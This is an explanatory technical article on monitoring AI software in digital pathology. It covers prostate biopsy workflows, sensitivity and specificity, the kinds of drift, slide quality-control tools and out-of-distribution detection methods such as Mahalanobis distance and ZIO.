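# Monitoring AI-assisted pathology: detecting anomalous slides, unusual model outputs and changing agreement with pathologists

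## How an AI-assisted pathology workflow runs and where it goes wrong

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue, traditionally through a microscope. Many hospitals now scan the glass slides and diagnose from a screen, so software can process the same images. The software is usually a neural network trained on past slides and their reports. It can mark tissue that resembles cancer, propose a grade or measure a tumour. Regulators and hospitals test it before they allow it into use. Afterwards, scanners, stain batches and patients keep changing, and the laboratory gets no signal when the software starts making more mistakes. Monitoring means looking for signs of this in the slides that go in, the software's outputs and what pathologists do with those outputs.

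Prostate biopsy is a well-documented example. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,613 cases at three English hospitals. Pathologists reported 1,049 of these with Paige Prostate, a commercial system that classifies each slide as suspicious for cancer or not and proposes a grade where it finds cancer. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examined the hazards of the same deployment.

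### One biopsy, from needle to report

A clinician takes thin tissue cores from the prostate with a needle. Laboratory staff fix the tissue, embed it in paraffin wax and cut sections from the block. At the hospital that Jia and colleagues describe, staff cut three sections at different depths and mount two on one slide and the third on another. Cores can break, or lie so close together that the software fails to separate them and its map of suspicious tissue spreads over benign areas. A technician could see either fault on the slide before any computer is used.

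The laboratory then stains the tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and the rest pink. A batch may come out paler than usual. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (Calderaro, Morement and colleagues, 2025) lists staining, tissue preparation and scanner settings among the reasons a model's performance declines in use. The earliest way to notice a pale batch is to compare it side by side with an older one.

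The scanner then produces a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital scan of the tissue. Part of the image may be out of focus, and Jia and colleagues name an out-of-focus slide as a possible cause of a missed cancer. Software can measure blur in the image file before the model runs.

The hospital's information system then selects the right slides by their specimen and stain codes, removes the patient's identity, sends the images to the AI software and links the returned results back to the patient. Slides are sometimes lost before the software analyses them. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva and colleagues, 2021), an older evaluation of Paige Prostate, reported 15 patients who each had one to three of their six specimens left unanalysed because scanning or image transfer had failed. Comparing the number of slides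 sent with the number of results returned would detect such a loss, but not a result attached to the wrong patient, because the totals would still match. To guard against that error, the hospital in the safety case generates a unique results link for each patient.

The model computes a score for the slide, which rises the more the tissue resembles cancer. The typical fault at this step is a confident wrong score on unfamiliar tissue. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (Patel, Parwani and Satturwar, 2025) points to rare cancer subtypes and artefacts that resemble tumour. The first sign of trouble would be in the score or the model's intermediate calculations, if the hospital can access them. Paige Prostate's detection module outputs a yes-or-no flag, and a laboratory that receives only flags can't see scores gradually moving towards the cut-off, although it can count the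 flags.

The threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a flag. A threshold that suited the developer's slides may flag too many or too few elsewhere. The three English hospitals used two makes of scanner and ran the same software with no local calibration, so an unsuitable threshold would have shown up first in the share of slides flagged at each site.

The pathologist then reviews the case, which means all the slides together. A missed slide does little harm if the software has correctly flagged another slide from the same patient. The main risk at this step is automation bias, where the pathologist accepts an output that they would have rejected using independent judgement. This can be detected only if the system stored the pathologist's opinion before the AI output appeared, and even then the record can mislead. In the English study, one pathologist saw a tiny focus, thought it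 was probably benign, and did not order an extra stain because the AI output was still to come. The AI flagged the focus, and the final diagnosis was low-grade cancer. The record makes it look as if the software caught a miss, but the pathologist would have ordered the stain if they had been working without the AI.

Finally, the signed report goes to a meeting of urologists, oncologists and pathologists, who decide on treatment. If cancer has been wrongly reported as benign, someone might first notice at that meeting, because the MRI scan suggests cancer. Otherwise, the error can be found only through a repeat biopsy, which may never happen.

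### Counting right and wrong answers

These counts from Browning and colleagues are for one hospital during the period when pathologists could see the AI output throughout. "Positive" means cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a label for small areas that look suspicious but do not support a cancer diagnosis.

| | Final diagnosis positive | Final diagnosis benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
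| AI: suspicious | 267 | 7 | 274 |
| AI: not suspicious | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Total | 269 | 67 | 336 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the software flags, here 267 of 269, or 99.3%. Specificity is the share of benign cases that it leaves unflagged, here 60 of 67, or 89.6%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, is 97.3%. Software that flagged every case would have an accuracy of 80% here, despite a specificity of zero. For this reason, Calderaro and colleagues advise against using accuracy when one class outnumbers the other.

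The operating point is the threshold in use together with the sensitivity and specificity it gives. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

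AUC can stay perfect while the software starts missing cancers. Suppose three cancers score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, three benign cases score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.25, the ranking stays the same and the AUC is still 1, but two of the three cancers now fall below the threshold. The same operating point can also perform differently from one laboratory to another. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* (2026) cites a classifier whose specificity ranged from 0.875 to 0.976 across outside test sites.

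### Why a laboratory cannot simply keep counting

A table like the one above needs a correct answer for every case. Researchers can produce these answers for a one-off test, but no routine service has the resources to do so for every biopsy. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), two specialist pathologists set the reference diagnosis for 150 slides and settled their disagreements by consensus. The software flagged all 109 malignant slides and cleared 38 of the 41 benign ones.

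The correct diagnosis, which is needed to check the software's output, may be confirmed late, never confirmed or disputed. Browning and colleagues put the follow-up needed to see an effect on prostate cancer outcomes at five to ten years. A benign report usually ends the investigation, so an error in it may never be found. Of the 17 positive cases that the software missed across the second-read and concurrent phases of their study, 15 were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a category with no clear criteria whose frequency varied between 2.9% and 9.2% of cases by site and phase. Grading is also inconsistent. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.63 among the study's own pathologists in a baseline exercise, and 0.51 and 0.38 between the software and unassisted pathologists at two hospitals.

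Measured accuracy is also hard to interpret because the pathologist who supplies the reference diagnosis has seen the AI's output. In the English study, the reference was the final signed diagnosis, "pathologist plus AI". Pathologists in the second-read phase committed to a diagnosis before looking at the AI output, while those in the concurrent phase could look from the start. The software was the same in both phases, but measured specificity rose from 59.0% in the second-read phase to 89.6% in the concurrent phase at one hospital, and from 76.9% to 82.4% at the other. Measured sensitivity also rose at both. Browning and colleagues attribute the change in specificity mostly to the small number of benign cases, which is plausible for the second hospital but less so for the first, where the two confidence intervals do not overlap. The same pattern would appear if pathologists leaned towards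 the software's answer, or if they searched unusually hard when they knew a comparison was coming. The data cannot separate these explanations, which makes such figures problematic as a running measure of accuracy.

Even if the laboratory knew the correct diagnosis for every case, evidence of a change in the miss rate would accumulate slowly. The hospital in the table reports about 1,000 prostate biopsies a year. At its disease and miss rates, that means about six missed positive cases a year. If the miss rate tripled, the laboratory would see roughly one extra miss a month.

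### What can shift, and when it matters

Drift is any change over time in the inputs, the outputs, the model's accuracy or the readers' behaviour, so the term is useful only when we specify which of these has changed. Three kinds of change in the cases matter most.

An acquisition shift changes how images look while the patients stay the same. For example, a laboratory might replace its scanner with one that makes every slide a little bluer and sharper. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, cites an example from radiology in which a software update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which women were recalled, even though the AI model had not changed.

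A prevalence shift is a change in the share of cases that have the disease. The malignant share of prostate biopsies ranged from 55% to 76% between the three English hospitals before the study began. If a laboratory's malignant share fell from 76% to 55%, for example because it took over biopsies from a clinic with healthier patients, the flagged share would drop from about 78% to 59% at the operating point in the table. The software would still distinguish cancer from benign tissue as well as before, but the proportion of flagged cases that are truly positive would fall from 97% to 92%.

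Concept drift changes the relation between an image and its correct diagnosis. Prostate cancer grading moved from Gleason scores to five Grade Groups after a proposal in 2013. Software that outputs both parts of a Gleason score can cope with a renaming like that through a lookup table. If a committee instead moves a pattern of glands from one grade to the next, the same image has a new correct answer and the model keeps producing the old one. Nothing about the slides or the scores looks different, so no monitor confined to images and outputs can detect this. It surfaces as disagreement with pathologists who have adopted the new criteria. (Rotalinti and colleagues also count a changed threshold as concept drift. That alters the operating point but leaves the correct diagnosis alone, and is better kept apart.)

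A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's sensitivity or specificity at the threshold in use, and benign otherwise. The bluer scanner may be harmless if the model's scores don't depend on that hue, while a slight loss of contrast that no pathologist notices could lower the scores of faint cancers to below the threshold. The size of a change in the images is therefore poor evidence of harm. A prevalence shift can also be harmful if the new patients have smaller or more unusual tumours than the old ones.

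### One case or the whole stream

Monitoring can cover a single case, to decide whether to use the prediction for that patient now, or a stream of cases, to decide whether something has changed across them. A blurred slide should be rescanned that day, but it may be unrelated to the quality of later slides. A uniform fall of 0.05 in scores can't be detected from any one case but is obvious after a few hundred.

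Checks on individual cases and checks on averages over time can each pass while the other fails. The College of American Pathologists' *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology* (2019) describes a teaching case in which software labels a cervical biopsy "benign reactive" when the cells suggest a herpes infection. Infection was not among the six categories the software could output, so the label was correct among those available. One such biopsy would not noticeably change any weekly average. A check on individual cases might catch it if the cells were unusual enough compared with the training slides. Averages would also stay stable for a model that has always missed 2% of cancers.

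### Four degrees of automation

How much a laboratory can observe depends on what it lets the software do.

With a *second check after sign-out*, the pathologist reports the case unaided, and the software then runs and raises an alert if its result differs from the report. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) describes a product that suits this role, with alerts for individual cases and slides that may contain a missed cancer. The laboratory keeps an independent human diagnosis and an AI output for every case, plus an expert verdict on the discrepancies it reviews, but it learns nothing about errors that the pathologist and the software both made. The English study ran a variant in which the check came just before sign-out, and 21 of 386 reports changed, five of them in ways that might have affected treatment. Collecting such data takes a lot of work. At one hospital 36% of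 cases needed adjudication under the protocol, and the third hospital abandoned the phase after 11 cases because data entry and adjudication took too long.

*Assistance during reading* shows the pathologist the AI output from the start. Every case still gets a human diagnosis, and the laboratory can also record how long it took and which extra tests the pathologist ordered, but it no longer gets an opinion formed independently of the AI. It may lose other evidence too. At the hospital in the table, the share of cases sent for immunohistochemistry, a stain for particular proteins that helps to settle doubtful areas, fell from 38.9% to 24.1%. This is a saving, as Browning and colleagues say, but the stains also provided a check on the diagnosis that was independent of both the pathologist's first impression and the software.

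*Triage* sorts cases before anyone reads them. If it only changes the reading order, pathologists still diagnose every case. If they skip the cases that the software clears, the laboratory has no diagnoses for the lower row of the table. It would read 274 cases, confirm 267 and conclude that 97% of flags were correct, but it could not calculate sensitivity because the two missed cases would be among the 62 that nobody opened. Laboratories have a large incentive to skip cleared cases. Patel and colleagues cite a Swedish simulation that projected an 80% reduction in biopsy cores needing manual review, without loss of clinically significant cancers.

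*Reporting without a pathologist* removes the human diagnosis from the flagged cases too. Patel and colleagues judged in late 2025 that regulatory frameworks for fully autonomous diagnosis were still underdeveloped, and the English hospitals used their software only under a pathologist's oversight. A laboratory that reported this way could monitor the model using only its images, the model's outputs, any findings from later biopsies and operations, and, if it paid for one, an audit sample of cases chosen by a stated rule for expert review.

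## Checking each slide before the model reads it

Before the diagnostic model runs, a laboratory can screen every whole-slide image for two problems. The image may be poor because of blur, a fold in the tissue or a bubble under the glass, or it may be sharp but show tissue that was absent from the model's training slides, such as a piece of colon in a queue of prostate biopsies. Both problems matter because most diagnostic models must choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "none of these". *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffusionQC* (2026) both warn that AI can fail silently on damaged slides, returning an answer that looks ordinary.

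### From a faulty image to a decision

A quality checker starts by separating tissue from bare glass. Older programs count anything darker than a set brightness as tissue. This is quick, but Weng and colleagues list many ways it goes wrong. Fat and faintly stained tissue are nearly as pale as the glass, so the program misses them, while scratches and the rims of bubbles are dark enough to count as tissue. These mistakes affect later checks, because the checker doesn't check missed tissue for blur. Newer checkers use a neural network trained on slides with the tissue outlined.

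The checker then looks for faults within the tissue. Handcrafted methods use a separate measurement for each fault. In a sharp image, brightness changes abruptly at the edge of every nucleus, so a region with only gradual changes is probably out of focus. A fold is a band of double thickness, so it looks darker than the tissue on either side. Pen ink has colours that the stain doesn't produce, and a bubble has a smooth, curved rim. A segmentation network learns these differences from examples and gives every pixel a label such as "fold", "out of focus" or "clean tissue".

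Missing tissue needs a different check because it does not appear in the detailed scan. Scanners take a low-resolution overview of the glass slide, then scan in detail only the area where they detect tissue. Comparing the two images shows what the scanner left out. Albert described in CAP Today a study of breast slides in which the missed tissue was always fat, sometimes containing small pieces of normal breast tissue. One such piece, at the edge of a slide, measured 1.5 mm, and the scanner would also have missed a tumour of that size in the same place.

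Next, the checker adds up the affected areas. Suppose a slide has 200 mm² of tissue, of which 8 mm² is blurred and 2 mm² is folded. The artefact area is 10 mm², or 5% of the tissue. The laboratory compares this percentage with a limit. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* (2026), a simulation with 544 slides from one day at a Portuguese laboratory, used limits of 1%, 5% and 10%. The percentage is easy to compute, but it's a crude guide to harm. On a needle biopsy with only 20 mm² of tissue, a blurred patch of 1 mm² is also 5%, and it could cover the only cancer on the slide, while the 10 mm² of artefact on the larger specimen might cover only fat.

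The laboratory's response to a rejected slide should depend on the fault. If the scanner failed to focus, a rescan will usually fix it. Staff need to clean ink and fingerprints off the glass before rescanning. A fold is in the section itself and will reappear in every scan, so the laboratory has to cut another section or accept the slide with that area marked. If a checker outputs only one overall score, staff have to identify the fault themselves.

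### HistoQC, PathProfiler and GrandQC

HistoQC, from 2019, uses pixel measurements rather than deep learning. It finds pen marks, bubbles, slide edges, blur, and slides stained darker or lighter than the rest of a collection. Weng and colleagues still recommend it for studying variation in stain. It is now less useful for detecting artefacts, and they cite a test on 49 annotated slides in which it achieved a Dice score of 0.54. The Dice score measures how closely the software's outline matches a human's. It is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two outlined areas, so identical outlines score 1 and outlines that don't overlap score 0. If both outlines cover 10 mm² and they share 5.4 mm², the score is 0.54.

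PathProfiler followed in 2022. According to *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, its developers trained a deep network on prostate slides to assess small patches at 5× magnification, both for common artefacts and for whether a pathologist could use the image for diagnosis. A further step turned the resulting map into a score for the whole slide, which they compared with the judgement of three specialists. (*DiffusionQC* groups PathProfiler with the tools that don't use deep learning, which is a mistake.)

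*Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* describes how an English hospital laboratory then ran PathProfiler live for three weeks in February and March 2023. The laboratory's information system automatically sent each newly scanned urological slide to PathProfiler. If the usability score was 0.4 or less, staff inspected the slide, cleaned it, scanned it again and repeated the check. After a second low score, they inspected the slide by hand and decided whether further action was worthwhile. PathProfiler was less reliable on large surgical specimens from organs other than the prostate, as expected from its training slides.

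GrandQC used a wider range of organs. Weng and colleagues trained one network on 208 slides to find tissue and another on 420 slides to find artefacts. The artefact network has versions for 5×, 7× and 10× magnification. The lower-magnification versions are faster but slightly less precise. The network labels folds, blur, pen marks, bubbles or slide edges, and dark spots or foreign objects, and treats the remaining tissue as clean. On an ordinary PC with a consumer graphics card, GrandQC finds the tissue on a slide in less than a second and the artefacts in less than a minute.

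To test the artefact network, a technician reproduced each kind of fault, which gave 318 slides of tissue from four organs. The Dice score for clean tissue was between 0.919 and 0.938, depending on the version. On a separate set of 100 slides, the score for separating tissue from background was 0.957. Scores for the individual artefacts were lower, mostly because the network confused one type with another. For example, it labelled about a quarter of the area of dark spots and foreign objects as bubble or slide edge. The technician had used synthetic threads as foreign objects, and these look a lot like the rim of a bubble. The confusion is harmless if the laboratory excludes every artefact from analysis, but it matters if staff use the label to decide whether to clean the glass or remount it.

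GrandQC's 0.92 or more isn't directly comparable with HistoQC's 0.54, because the slides were different and GrandQC's figure is for clean tissue, which is generally easier to outline than a thin fold. Weng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running GrandQC, HistoQC, PathProfiler and a third tool on the same test slides, and found GrandQC better by a large margin. However, they had made the test slides themselves, and PathProfiler had to assess organs it wasn't designed for.

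Early versions of GrandQC mislabelled melanin, the dark pigment in many melanomas, as air bubbles. Adding melanoma slides to the training set mostly solved this, but GrandQC can still mislabel very dark melanomas of the eye. If a laboratory excluded every region labelled as a bubble, it would remove the tumour from its diagnostic model's input. Weng and colleagues advise ignoring the bubble label in such cases, which is fairly easy if the laboratory knows in advance that the specimen might be a melanoma.

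Weng and colleagues tested existing diagnostic AI tools on 33 benign regions of bowel and 105 benign regions of lung. Artefacts led the tools to report tumour in 7 of the bowel regions and 18 of the lung regions. Masking the artefacts with GrandQC eliminated all of these errors. However, masking can't recover a cancer hidden by an artefact, so the group suggests alerting a pathologist when the masked area is large.

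GrandQC also works only on slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). The checker SlideInspect (Scotto, 2026) handles several stains and takes about 73 seconds per slide.

### Quality checks at full volume

The best available evidence on running a checker at scale comes from a study of AIRAQc, a commercial product that a large cancer centre put into routine use. ReachMD's *AI Quality Control Deployment Reshapes Whole-Slide Workflow* (2026) summarises the study, which appeared in the *Journal of Pathology Informatics*. Scanned images wait in a staging area while AIRAQc checks them for missing tissue, folds, bubbles, blur, knife lines, and pen marks or dark spots. It then applies preset limits to accept each image or send it for rescanning or reprocessing. The hospital's clinical systems receive an image only after this decision, and AIRAQc never alters the original file.

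The centre first ran AIRAQc in silent mode on 4,250 consecutive H&E slides from 690 cases, so its results did not affect any work. AIRAQc reported quality problems in 9% of the cases (about 62), and human reviewers agreed with it 91% of the time, which implies five or six false alarms. The investigators also reported that 8% of slides had significant defects, mainly blur and missing tissue above a 6% limit, that the technicians' routine partial check would not have detected.

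These percentages are hard to reconcile. Eight per cent of 4,250 slides is 340 slides. If all 340 came from the 62 flagged cases, those cases would average more than five defective slides each, yet the average case had only about six slides in total. The case and slide figures probably use different definitions of a defect. The 91% covers only flagged cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how many faults AIRAQc missed.

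Once live, the system received 103,094 images in a month, of which 94,995 were suitable for analysis. The images came from ten subspecialties and included several stains. Analysis took an average of 17 seconds per image, and artefacts made up an average of 1.91% of the image. On busy days the laboratory processed more than 6,000 slides, which would take more than 28 hours one at a time, so the system must have analysed slides in parallel. Monitoring over 20 weeks and more than 600,000 slides found no evidence of "performance drift". ReachMD does not specify whether this refers to the checker's accuracy, its speed or the share of slides it flagged. Showing that accuracy was stable would have required people to review a sample of slides throughout the 20 weeks.

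The study shows that a laboratory can check every slide at this volume without delaying the work. It did not measure diagnostic accuracy, later errors avoided or patient outcomes, so it is still unknown whether the checks lead to fewer wrong diagnoses. All the clinical data came from one model of scanner.

A smaller example suggests the gain may be modest. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool whose false positives had annoyed pathologists. Their average confidence score was 2.5, below the target of 2.7. After the team added HistoQC to filter out artefacts outside the tissue and made other improvements, the score rose only to 2.6. They then retrained the diagnostic model on image patches that pathologists had marked as wrong.

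Scanner manufacturers are now building such checks into their products. LabMedica's *AI Tool Identifies Slide Artifacts to Speed Digital Pathology Diagnosis* (2026) reported in August 2026 on a system that combines clinical scanning with quality control cleared by the US regulator. An abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) describes Aperio iQC, which orders rescans automatically. In a trial on 1,242 slides, it resolved 93% of digital artefacts without human help. However, the investigators had added to the natural faults by digitally cutting tissue out of some images. The glass slides behind those images were intact, so a rescan would be expected to fix them, and the figure may be lower for natural faults.

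iQC, a research system with a confusingly similar name, predicts from the images what kind of procedure the patient had, for example a needle biopsy or the removal of the whole prostate, and compares this with the hospital's records. A mismatch suggests that the image is unusable or belongs to a different specimen. Pathologists don't have to annotate anything, because the records already list the procedure. Unlike a search for blur and folds, this check can reveal a sharp slide filed under the wrong specimen, but it is limited to what the records contain.

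### Measuring how unfamiliar a slide is

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each slide is a point in a "feature space", and slides with similar tissue lie close together. Slides from a period or site where the model's performance was accepted form the reference set. An out-of-distribution input, meaning a case unlike those the model was trained or validated on, should lie far from this set.

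Straight-line distance is a poor measure of "far" because features often vary together. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new slide's list of features, μ is the average list for the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that are common in the reference set and more to rare ones.

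Suppose there are just two features, how crowded the nuclei are and how blue the image is, each measured in standard deviations from the reference average. (Real features rarely have such a clear meaning.) Haematoxylin turns nuclei blue, so crowded slides are usually bluer, and we can set the correlation at 0.8. For a slide that deviates by a and b on the two features, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

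Slide A is 2 standard deviations above average on both features, so its D² is (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36 = 4.4. Slide B is 2 standard deviations above average for crowding but 2 below for blueness, so its D² is (4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36 = 40. Both slides are the same straight-line distance from the average. Slide A just has a lot of nuclei, but slide B has a combination of features that almost never occurs in the reference set, perhaps because the stain was weak. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of reference slides have a D² below 6.0, so a detector with this limit would accept A and flag B.

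A laboratory never knows the true average and covariance and has to estimate them. Hotelling's T-squared is the related statistic for this situation, and it can also test several slides together:

T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − μ)

In this formula, x̄ is the average of n new slides and S is the estimated covariance. For a single slide, T² has the same form as D², but its limit must allow for error in the estimates. With only 20 reference slides, the 95% limit for one new slide rises from 6.0 to about 7.9. T² becomes more sensitive as n grows. A slide that deviates by 1 on both features has a D² of only 1.1, well below the limit. Nine slides with that average deviation have a T² of 10, which exceeds the limit of 6.0 for a large reference set.

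Real embeddings often have hundreds of features. With 768 features, S has no inverse unless there are more than 768 reference slides, and the inverse remains unstable until there are many more. Laboratories can avoid this problem by first compressing the features into a smaller number. When a model has several diagnostic classes, detectors usually measure the distance to the average of each class and use the smallest distance, so that a normal example of an uncommon class doesn't count as anomalous.

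### ZIO: using text as well as images

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, propose ZIO (Zero-Shot-Informed One-Shot), a method that needs only one example slide per class. It uses a vision-language foundation model, a large network trained so that a pathology image and a matching written description have similar embeddings. For a diagnostic model that sorts lung cancers into adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, ZIO works as follows.

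1. **Text prototype.** Insert the name of each class and its synonyms into stock phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma". Convert each phrase into an embedding, scale it to length 1, average the results and rescale the average to length 1.
2. **Image prototype.** Take one slide of each class and convert it into an embedding in the same space, also of length 1.
3. **Shrinkage.** Pull the image prototype towards the text prototype: w = norm((1 − α) × image + α × text), where "norm" means rescaling to length 1. Kahya and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives each half the weight.
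4. **Score.** Multiply the new slide's embedding z by each class prototype and keep the largest result: s = max(z · w). As every vector has length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between the slide and the nearest class, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.
5. **Threshold.** Flag the slide if s falls below a cut-off chosen so that 95% of familiar slides pass.

A small example shows why shrinkage might help. Suppose the text prototype is (1, 0), and the one example slide has an odd colour that puts the image prototype at (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary slide of the class at (0.96, 0.28) and an unfamiliar slide at (0, 1) that shares the odd colour both score 0.80 against the image prototype, so the detector can't separate them. Shrinkage moves the prototype to (0.89, 0.45), and the ordinary slide then scores 0.98 and the unfamiliar one 0.45.

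This version uses TITAN, a foundation model that summarises a whole slide in 768 numbers. Another version uses CONCH, which gives 512 numbers for each small patch. Most patches on a cancer slide don't show cancer, so the CONCH version builds the image prototype from the ten patches that best match the text prototype. For a new slide, it averages the ten best-matching patches for each class and again keeps the highest score.

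Kahya and colleagues tested both versions of ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five public collections. In the main comparison, the familiar slides showed the two lung cancers, and the unfamiliar ones showed cancers of other organs or had a different type of stain. They compared ZIO with 40 existing detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, and gave all of them the same embeddings. Both versions of ZIO had a higher average AUC than any of the other detectors for ranking familiar slides above unfamiliar ones. The table shows some results for the whole-slide version.

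| Unfamiliar slides | AUC: Mahalanobis | AUC: ZIO | Wrongly passed: Mahalanobis | Wrongly passed: ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 33% | 5% |
| Colon cancer | 0.95 | 0.99 | 31% | 7% |
| Breast cancer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 42% | 23% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.91 | 0.97 | 51% | 19% |
| Rare lung cancers | 0.80 | 0.87 | not given | not given |

The "wrongly passed" columns matter most to a laboratory. At the cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar slides, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly passes half of the pancreatic cancers despite an AUC of 0.91, and ZIO wrongly passes about one in five. It is also hard to predict from biology how different a cancer will look. Kahya and colleagues classed endometrial cancer as an easy case and colon cancer as a difficult one, but ZIO wrongly passed 38% of the endometrial slides.

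The rare lung cancers are closest to what a laboratory would worry about, because the specimen label would be correct but the diagnostic model would have no suitable answer. ZIO also does worst on them in the table. In a similar test, the familiar classes were seven rare brain tumours and the unfamiliar ones were 118 other types. The whole-slide version had an AUC of 0.93 and wrongly passed 28% of slides, while the patch version had an AUC of 0.75 and wrongly passed 71%. Kahya and colleagues suggest that patches may lack the wider context needed to tell these tumours apart.

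The main argument for combining text and images is that they fail in different circumstances. In one whole-slide test, the familiar slides had an antibody stain and the unfamiliar ones were H&E slides of brain tumours. The text prototype alone had an AUC of 0.15, so it usually ranked the slides the wrong way round, while the combined prototype scored above 0.99. In the main lung comparison, the image prototype's results varied most, depending on which example slide it came from.

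There are two reasons to be cautious about ZIO's lead. First, most of the rival detectors are built for a particular type of image-classification network, so Kahya and colleagues reshaped each embedding to fit such a network, which they trained on 1,293 slides. They acknowledge that a much simpler classifier is more usual for such embeddings, and the Mahalanobis detector might have done better with one. Second, the familiar slides in the main comparison all came from a single collection. ZIO also did well on the unfamiliar slides that came from that collection, so it can't just be recognising the source. But the comparison provides no false-alarm rate for ordinary lung cancers from a new hospital, which a laboratory would need to know before using ZIO. Kahya and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pathology detectors did not generalise well to outside slides.

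### Why neither check can replace the other

A quality checker such as GrandQC is trained to recognise clean tissue from many different organs, because a checker that flagged every new organ would be of little use. As a result, it does not flag a sharp section of kidney in a prostate queue, or a rare tumour. When a quality checker does flag unfamiliar tissue, as GrandQC did with melanin, it identifies the wrong problem, and staff may waste time cleaning a slide that has nothing wrong with it.

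An unfamiliarity score has the opposite weakness, because it can miss small or slight defects. If blur affects ten of a slide's 2,000 patches, an average over all patches moves by only 0.5% of the change in the blurred ones, which is too little to cross a cut-off even if those ten contain the only cancer. Methods that select patches can be worse. The patch version of ZIO keeps only the ten patches that most resemble a known class, so if the blurred patches no longer resemble any class, it discards them and scores the slide on clean ones. Many foundation models are also trained to give similar embeddings for altered copies of the same image, which makes them less sensitive to slight changes of colour or focus.

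Checking quality first makes sense because bad blur alone may make a slide look unfamiliar, and rescanning takes less effort than a pathologist's review. A sharp slide of an ordinary cancer can pass both the quality check and the check for unfamiliar slides and still receive the wrong label if the diagnostic model is weak on that pattern. The only clues to the error will then be in the model's output. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels with a chosen error rate, is one way to use them.

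### What a false alarm costs

When a quality checker raises a false alarm, a technician has to find the glass slide, inspect it, perhaps clean it, scan it again and wait for the new result. Estimates of how often this work is needed vary widely. Patel, Shaker and colleagues (2022), in *Types and frequency of whole slide imaging scan failures*, found a failure rate of 1.19% in a busy laboratory. In *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology*, the scanning team checked about 10% of slides by hand, and pathologists then sent back 29 of 20,635 slides in a month, or 0.14%. AIRAQc's silent trial found significant defects on 8% of slides.

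For a laboratory that scans 1,000 slides a day, this is the difference between one or two rescans and 80, which would take nearly seven hours if each took a technician five minutes. Pathologists probably tolerate many defects that AIRAQc would flag, because they can see that the blurred area is only fat or can make the diagnosis from the next section. These defects may affect a diagnostic model more, so the pathologists' complaint rate isn't a safe guide either. A laboratory could set the limit better by blurring slides with known diagnoses by increasing amounts and seeing when the model starts to misdiagnose them.

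False alarms about unfamiliar tissue take up pathologists' time. Suppose that five of the 1,000 daily slides are unfamiliar and the detector catches four of them, roughly ZIO's rate for pancreatic cancer. A cut-off that passes 95% of familiar slides also flags about 50 ordinary ones, so only four of the 54 alarms are genuine. If pathologists read every slide anyway, a false alarm means little more than losing the AI output for that slide. If they skip the cases that the software clears, each false alarm can add a slide to their workload, and they may stop taking alarms seriously after a few weeks in which more than nine in ten are false. Passing 99% of familiar slides would cut the false alarms to about ten a day, but the detector would then miss more of the unfamiliar slides.

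Laboratories can compare the specimen code with the list of organs the model is approved for. This stops most slides of the wrong organ without any statistics, as long as the code is correct. The unfamiliarity score is then needed mainly for mislabelled slides and rare tumours of the right organ.

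## Detecting change in the stream of incoming slides

An update to a scanner's software might make every slide image slightly paler. No image is blurred or far from the reference set, so each one passes both the quality check and the check for unfamiliar tissue. The change becomes visible only when a laboratory compares many recent images with many older ones. An input monitor makes this comparison automatically. It needs no diagnoses, so it can run every day, but it can't show whether the model now makes more mistakes.

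### Choosing which slides to compare

The laboratory first picks a reference set of slides from a period when it had checked the model's accuracy. It then describes each slide by its metadata, such as the scanner, stain code, specimen type and patient's age, and by features of the image, such as its average colour or its embedding. Each day the monitor gathers the latest slides into a window and compares them with the reference set. It raises an alert if the two differ by more than ordinary windows usually differ from each other.

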